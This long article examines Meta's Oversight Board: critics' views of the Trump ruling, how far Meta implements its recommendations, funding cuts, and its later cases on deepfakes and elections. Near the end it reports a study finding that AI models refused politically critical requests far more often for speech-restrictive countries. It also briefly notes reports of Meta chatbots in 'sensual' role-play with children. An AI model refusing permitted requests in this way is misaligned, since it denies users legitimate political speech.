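Meta later used the protocol it wrote after Trump's suspension to reject a request from the board. In 2023 the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, the prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also asked Meta to suspend his accounts, but Meta refused. According to a Washington Post report in the Media Law Resource Center's panel reading, Meta applied the protocol and found that the video was not posted during a crisis. The Cambodian government praised Meta's "fair judgment" and declared the board's members unwelcome in the country. The protocol had limited Facebook's discretion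 with a clear rule, as the board wanted, but Meta had written that rule and also decided what counted as a crisis.

### Whether the board absorbs blame

Critics used the Trump case to argue that the board helped Facebook to escape responsibility, but they meant at least three different things by it. The simplest is that the board takes the blame for unpopular decisions. Klonick herself had this doubt when she attended the New York workshop in 2019, telling Radiolab that she had seen the board as something on which Facebook could "scapegoat its really crappy decisions". Brookings' *Trump deplatforming decision highlights the impotence of Facebook’s Oversight Board* puts it more formally, as "outsourcing the hard decisions on content with little downside". (Brookings, a think tank, discloses in the article that Facebook is one of its donors.)

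Several campaign groups agreed that Facebook was passing on responsibility. *Civil rights and watchdog groups react to Facebook Oversight Board decision* (Hendrix, 2021) collected their statements the day after the ruling. Erin Shields of MediaJustice said Facebook's leaders should have banned Trump permanently without creating a board "to deflect responsibility", and Angelo Carusone of Media Matters called the board a "fig leaf". He said every other major platform Trump used had banned him without such a procedure. Clegg, however, wrote in June that some companies had left open the possibility of Trump's return.

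Zuckerberg had told Klonick in 2020 that the board was not meant to take pressure off him or the company. In January 2020, Harris had also denied that it was a way for Facebook to avoid its hardest decisions. Both denials came before the board had heard a case, and the ruling contradicts them on one point, because the board found that Facebook had tried to avoid its responsibilities. That finding weakens Harris's defence of Facebook, but the board also refused to let the company avoid them, which supports his defence of the institution. After the ruling, Klonick had largely put aside her old doubt. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Did the Facebook Oversight Board drop the ball on Trump?* (2021), she said the members took their role very seriously and would not "carry water" for Facebook by making the choices it wanted to avoid.

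Facebook's submission to the board further complicates the charge. The company argued that it should keep "operational flexibility" to take further action, including a permanent ban. It was asking the board to approve a broad power that it meant to keep using, not to take the decision over. If the board had agreed, Facebook would have kept that power with an independent body's approval. The board did approve the original restriction, and Clegg cited that approval the same day.

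### Whether it forestalls regulation

Julie Cohen predicted before the ruling that the board would help Facebook avoid regulation. Afterwards Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, called it "a ruse to stave off regulatory action". In an Associated Press report, Robinson mainly complained that arguments over single posts distract from the business model. "It's much easier to talk about Donald Trump," he said, than about algorithms that amplify some kinds of content. Yael Eisenstat, who had worked on the integrity of political advertising at Facebook in 2018, thought the board had made the right choice but that the attention it drew was exactly what Facebook wanted.

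Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses technology companies, told the Columbia Journalism Review that attention should instead go to a federal privacy law. She wanted the law to limit what data companies could collect and how they could use it, with penalties stronger than fines. Such a law would directly affect the advertising business, which no ruling on a post can do.

Facebook replied that it had never presented the board as a replacement for regulation, and Clegg repeated in June that the company wanted "thoughtful regulation". A company can say this without giving anything up until a legislature proposes something specific. Klonick's reply was better. She said that breaking up Facebook would not settle how to moderate speech across the world, so somebody would still have to work on that problem. She and Maréchal could both be right, since a privacy law and a board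 could exist together. Maréchal's argument depends on the board taking attention that would otherwise go to legislation, and neither she nor Robinson named a bill that had failed for this reason.

Robinson's complaint about the business model has firmer support. The board tried to look beyond Trump's two posts by asking how the News Feed had spread his claims. Facebook would not answer, and the board, unlike a regulator with the power to demand documents, could not force it to. In March 2022 Michael McConnell, a co-chair, said that the board negotiated with Meta over what it could review. Clegg and Harris often took part in those talks, according to The Washington Times (2022).

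### Whether the board handed the decision back

Other critics complained that the board had not decided enough. Brookings argued that the board could not send the choice back to Facebook, or "return to sender", and still expect people to take it seriously as a check on the company. Kyle Taylor of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a critics' group set up in 2020, called the ruling "a desperate attempt to have it both ways". Muslim Advocates, a civil rights group, objected that Facebook could now let Trump return within six months.

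This complaint is in tension with the charge that the board absorbs blame. If the board had banned Trump for life, it would have relieved Facebook of its hardest decision and given critics of outsourcing a much better example. Brookings makes both objections, which are compatible only if the board attracts attention and credit without making a real decision of its own.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, defended the board on this point. It welcomed the board's "refusal to make Facebook's tough decisions for it" and called the ruling a "needed indictment" of opaque and inconsistent moderation, but added that no amount of oversight could make moderation at Facebook's scale easy to get right. John Samples, a board member from the libertarian Cato Institute, had defended similar restraint before the ruling. He told Klonick, when discussing the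 board's silence over the looting post, that "moralistic ranting" would change nothing, but that an institution that slowly answered hard questions might.

Appeal courts often send a sentence back when the judge below had no legal basis for it, so the board had good precedent for returning the penalty to Facebook. But those judges work under laws that someone else wrote. Facebook wrote its scale of penalties after the ruling, with Trump's case in front of it, and applied the maximum penalty to him on the day it announced the scale. The scale gave Trump an end date and would at least let future offenders know what to expect. But the board had condemned the indefinite suspension because no published rule provided for it, and in January 2021 no published rule had provided for a two-year suspension either.

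## The board's record since 2021, and how far it changed Meta

The board was most prominent during the Trump case. Three months before that ruling, Harris said the board might grow if it worked and enough people came to believe in it, and might one day have regional tribunals beneath it. Many lawyers, journalists and campaign groups have since accepted the board, but it has grown much less than Harris hoped, mainly because Meta decides how far it may grow.

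### How much it grew

In its first five years the board published more than 200 decisions and 317 policy recommendations, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. That is about 40 decisions a year, well below the 100 or so that Jamal Greene had expected. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025. The board's review of its own record, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, gives no total for reversals. It puts the membership at 21, one more than in May 2020.

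The board's remit has widened. It can now hear appeals against posts that Meta left up, order warning screens and take cases from Threads, and in 2026 it began a pilot on decisions about accounts. Its founders had hoped that other companies would submit to it or copy it, but the five-year report concedes that none has.

The report mentions no regional tribunals either. The nearest comparison is Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that reviews social media disputes across the European Union. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes received between April 2025 and March 2026, over half of them eligible. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. These figures support Harris's view that regional bodies could hear far more cases than one global board, but they do not show that belief in the board led to the centre's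 creation, which was the other part of his prediction.

### What "implemented" covers

Meta has implemented 75 per cent of the board's recommendations, according to the board's own assessment. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that a committee of board members assesses progress from public data and internal data that Meta supplies. The five-year report does not give the share of the 75 per cent that Meta carried out in full.

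The board and Meta also label recommendations differently. In its table of Meta's responses, the board has a label for recommendations that Meta says it has carried out, or was already following, without publishing anything to prove it. The board gave that label to its request, after the breast cancer case, for regular audits of a sample of automated removals. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* defines "complete" as full or partial implementation "in line with our response", so if Meta agrees to half of what the board asked for and does that half, it can call the recommendation complete. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and two were to receive no further updates.

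Meta can report that it has carried out a recommendation while the board still has concerns, as happened with one about elections. In 2023, after Meta's failures around the Brazilian presidential election, the board asked the company to build a framework for measuring its work on elections and to publish the results. Meta reported in June 2025 that it had done so. The board called this a positive step, although it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public metrics showing how well its enforcement worked.

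Other recommendations did change what people could post. Meta used to remove posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", near the name of a person or organisation it had designated as dangerous. Meta told the board that the word accounted for more removals worldwide than any other. In a 2024 opinion, the board said that "shaheed" has several meanings and is not always praise, and asked Meta to stop removing it automatically. Meta carried out most of this advice. The board's data team then found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5 per cent. Events in the news could explain some of that rise, but the rule change affected far more people than a ruling on a single post could have.

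Meta also agreed to allow "marg bar Khamenei" during the Iranian protests that began in 2022, after the board argued that the slogan meant "down with Khamenei" and was not a threat. Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 per cent. This is better evidence than the "shaheed" figure because it compares the same pages, groups and accounts over time.

Meta has refused other requests. It declined a recommendation about reversing removals of permitted adult nudity after assessing its feasibility. Requests for error rates have often failed, as the one about cross-check did in 2021. After Meta later removed posts about abortion by mistake, the board asked it to publish regular data on how accurately it enforces its rule against violence and incitement, and Meta has not done so. It did give the board some figures on cross-check, including a 96 per cent fall in the time taken to clear most reviews,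 so it seems more willing to report improvements than to release data that would let outsiders calculate its error rates.

### The policy change of January 2025

In early January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and replaced it with notes written by volunteers, like those on X. It also dropped hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people, and stopped searching for many kinds of violation and instead waited for users to report them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*. Zuckerberg tied the change to Trump's election, which he called a "cultural tipping point".

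Meta had not consulted the board about the new hate speech rules. "This actually came as a surprise to us," said Michael McConnell, a co-chair (Hetzner, 2025, *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision to relax hate speech*). Yet McConnell and three colleagues had just signed a statement in which they welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking and said they looked forward to working with the company on the details. Platformer called the statement "bizarrely upbeat".

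McConnell was much less positive on American public radio a few days later. Speaking for himself, he said the timing made it look as though Meta was "buckling to political pressure", and that he would have preferred the reforms to come at a less partisan time. As co-chair, he added that fact-checking had been controversial mainly in the United States, while about 90 per cent of Facebook's users live elsewhere. He was not confident that volunteers would solve the problem. McConnell is a conservative, so his criticism is hard to attribute to a general preference for stricter moderation.

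In April the board formally criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying publicly how it had studied their effects on human rights beforehand, if at all. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* quotes the passage. GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* reports that the board also urged the company to assess the "potential adverse effects". But in two closely watched cases about anti-trans speech, a divided board upheld Meta's decisions to leave the posts up.

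Meta did not reverse course. In August 2025, its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) praised the board's influence, "especially our work to reduce over-enforcement while protecting free expression". That made the board sound like a partner in the January policy. Later that year, the board took up the question of how Meta should extend the volunteer notes to other countries. Meta had already replaced the fact-checkers in the United States, and it was asking what to consider in a rollout, not whether the American change had been wise. In March 2026, the board found that the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checking, according to a news summary in finanzen.at's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026).

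The episode shows the main weakness in the board's powers. Much of what Meta changed in January was not a decision about any post, so the board had nothing to overturn. Users could not appeal against the end of fact-checking, or against Meta's choice to stop looking for violations that nobody had reported. Even if the board had ordered Meta to remove both anti-trans posts, that would not have restored any of the deleted rules. Meta had promised to respond to the board's advice on policy, but had not promised to ask for it before acting.

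This also undercuts Harris's first reason for having a board, since Meta acted on its own when it made its largest change to its speech rules in years. Harris can't be blamed for that, because he had left the governance post more than a year earlier, but the design he defended left the company free to do it.

### Grants instead of an endowment

Meta funded the board through a series of further grants rather than the endowment Heather Moore had brought up on the January 2020 press call. It added $150 million in 2022 and in 2024 promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In May 2026, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor and a co-chair of the board, announced money to keep it running through 2028. He called the money a "top-up"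 and said Meta would keep referring difficult cases.

Meta's announcement omitted the amount of the funding and the fact that the company had transferred only half of a reduced sum for 2028, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports, from unnamed sources, that Meta cut the board's money significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years and told members it might stop paying after 2028. The sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases. One option under discussion was for the trust to break with Meta and set up a new body to serve other platforms.

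The first grant was meant to fund the board for about six years, but the latest extended its funding by only about one year. Kate Klonick, who had defended the original arrangement, now thinks the funding limits members' "willingness to push back", because for many of them the job is "a very nice paycheck".

Platformer offers some evidence for this. In 2025, journalists and former employees revealed that Meta had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" role-play with children, and that it had projected $16 billion in 2024 revenue from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this reporting. The board did not respond publicly. Carozza agreed that the board could speak more generally, but blamed its habit of behaving like a court, which waits for cases. Either explanation would account for the silence. The April rebuke counts against the simplest version of Klonick's view,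 since the board issued it knowing it would need more money within a few years.

### Deepfakes, banned accounts and elections

In September 2026 the board ordered Meta to remove two AI-generated videos from Facebook. In one, a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to excuse rape by refugees. She and another user reported it, but no human reviewed their reports or appeals. When the board asked, Meta replied that the video broke no rule and did not need an AI label.

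The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) records several disagreements among the members. The majority found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought the video targeted the politician's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserved more protection. The majority would not have removed the video as misinformation, but wanted a "High Risk AI" label on it. Another minority would have removed it on that ground too, partly because Meta applies few such labels in practice.

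The second video mocked a young Muslim campaigner. Across the two cases, the board made nine recommendations and called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The councillor's video had by then been online for about ten months. Removing it showed that the rewritten hate speech policy could still support a ruling against Meta, but fixing the wider problem depended on recommendations that Meta could refuse.

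At the board's urging, Meta had already begun labelling AI-generated content. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users saw more than 360 million labelled items and clicked on the labels of about 6 million, or less than 2%. A label can inform someone who never clicks on it, so the low click rate doesn't prove that the policy failed. But the number of labels is weak evidence of how many people they kept from being deceived.

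The pilot on account bans covers a subject that users could not bring to the board in 2020. An early ruling concerned an account that Meta had permanently disabled for severe threats against a journalist. The ruling's summary in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* notes concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. On 2 December 2026 the board took a case about an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and had posted only a profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. The account's owner had not appealed. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta referred the case because it sometimes bans an account over a single element of its profile.

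The board has begun to comment on elections without waiting for a case. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterms, its co-chairs criticised Meta for wrongly removing an Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to Combs (2026) in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*. The co-chairs asked why No Kings accounts were not on the cross-check list, which exists to prevent such mistakes, and reminded Meta of its 2025 promise of more speech and fewer errors. Carozza had told Platformer a year earlier that acting like a court "has constrained us". The statement came faster than any ruling could have, but it was not binding on Meta.

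### The plan to advise AI companies

The board also wants to apply its experience to AI products, including chatbots and agents. It can do research on them without anyone's permission, and in July 2026 it published a study of ten commercial models from six providers. The models refused 34 per cent of politically critical requests involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14 per cent for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026).

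Formal work for other companies would require changes to the board's legal documents. Meta had so far declined to move forward, according to an Engadget investigation summarised in GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. Harris had treated growth as a result of public belief. The board has a plan and some relevant experience, but Meta can still stop it from expanding.

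### Whether acceptance was the right goal

Harris's condition that enough people believe in the board had largely been met among specialists by 2024. Evelyn Douek writes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that newspapers were reporting the board's rulings much as they report a court's, the main legal databases carried them, and the Israeli Supreme Court had cited the board as an example of the due process that Meta offers. She thinks the board deserves some of this respect because it had achieved meaningful independence, exposed some of Meta's hidden systems, and won reforms that campaigners had sought for years without success.

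Douek's main objection is that acceptance is a poor measure of success. The board relies on international human rights law, which was written for governments. In Douek's view, it applies that law shallowly and never explains which idea of free speech should govern a private platform. It tracks Meta's adoption of its recommendations more closely than it tracks benefits to users. In the hardest cases, it has often avoided giving a definite answer. Douek argues that the political environment rewards this caution, because a body can gain standing through careful procedure while leaving difficult questions open.

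The five-year report answers part of this. The board acknowledges that applying state obligations to a company takes "interpretation and imagination", and says that a consistent legal test makes its rulings easier to follow. It has also begun to measure effects, as with "shaheed" and the Iranian slogan, although a count of posts still falls short of what Douek asked for. Klonick rates the reasoning more highly than Douek does, calling it more "legal and rigorous" than she had expected.

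Part of the disagreement is about what kind of institution the board should resemble. Zuckerberg compared it to a supreme court, which can bind everyone below it. Klonick now compares it to a European inquisitorial body, which actively gathers evidence and views. The board also resembles an international human rights tribunal, because it depends on human rights law and on the cooperation of the party it judges. By that standard, 40 rulings a year and a mixed record of compliance are less disappointing. But governments set up such tribunals by treaty, while Meta alone can decide to stop paying for the board.

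Platformer thinks the board should give up the court model, and doubts that most users of Facebook and Instagram know it exists. Klonick gave it a reluctant C, but said she would still have wanted Meta to try it. She thinks its greatest benefit has been giving civil society groups an open way to reach the company, which once required knowing someone who worked there. Carozza says the board has been most valuable outside the United States, especially in the global South. Platformer's less flattering explanation is that the board does the most good in the places Meta's leaders care about least. The changes on "shaheed" and the Iranian slogan fit that explanation, as does Meta's not consulting the board in January 2025, when American politics was at stake.
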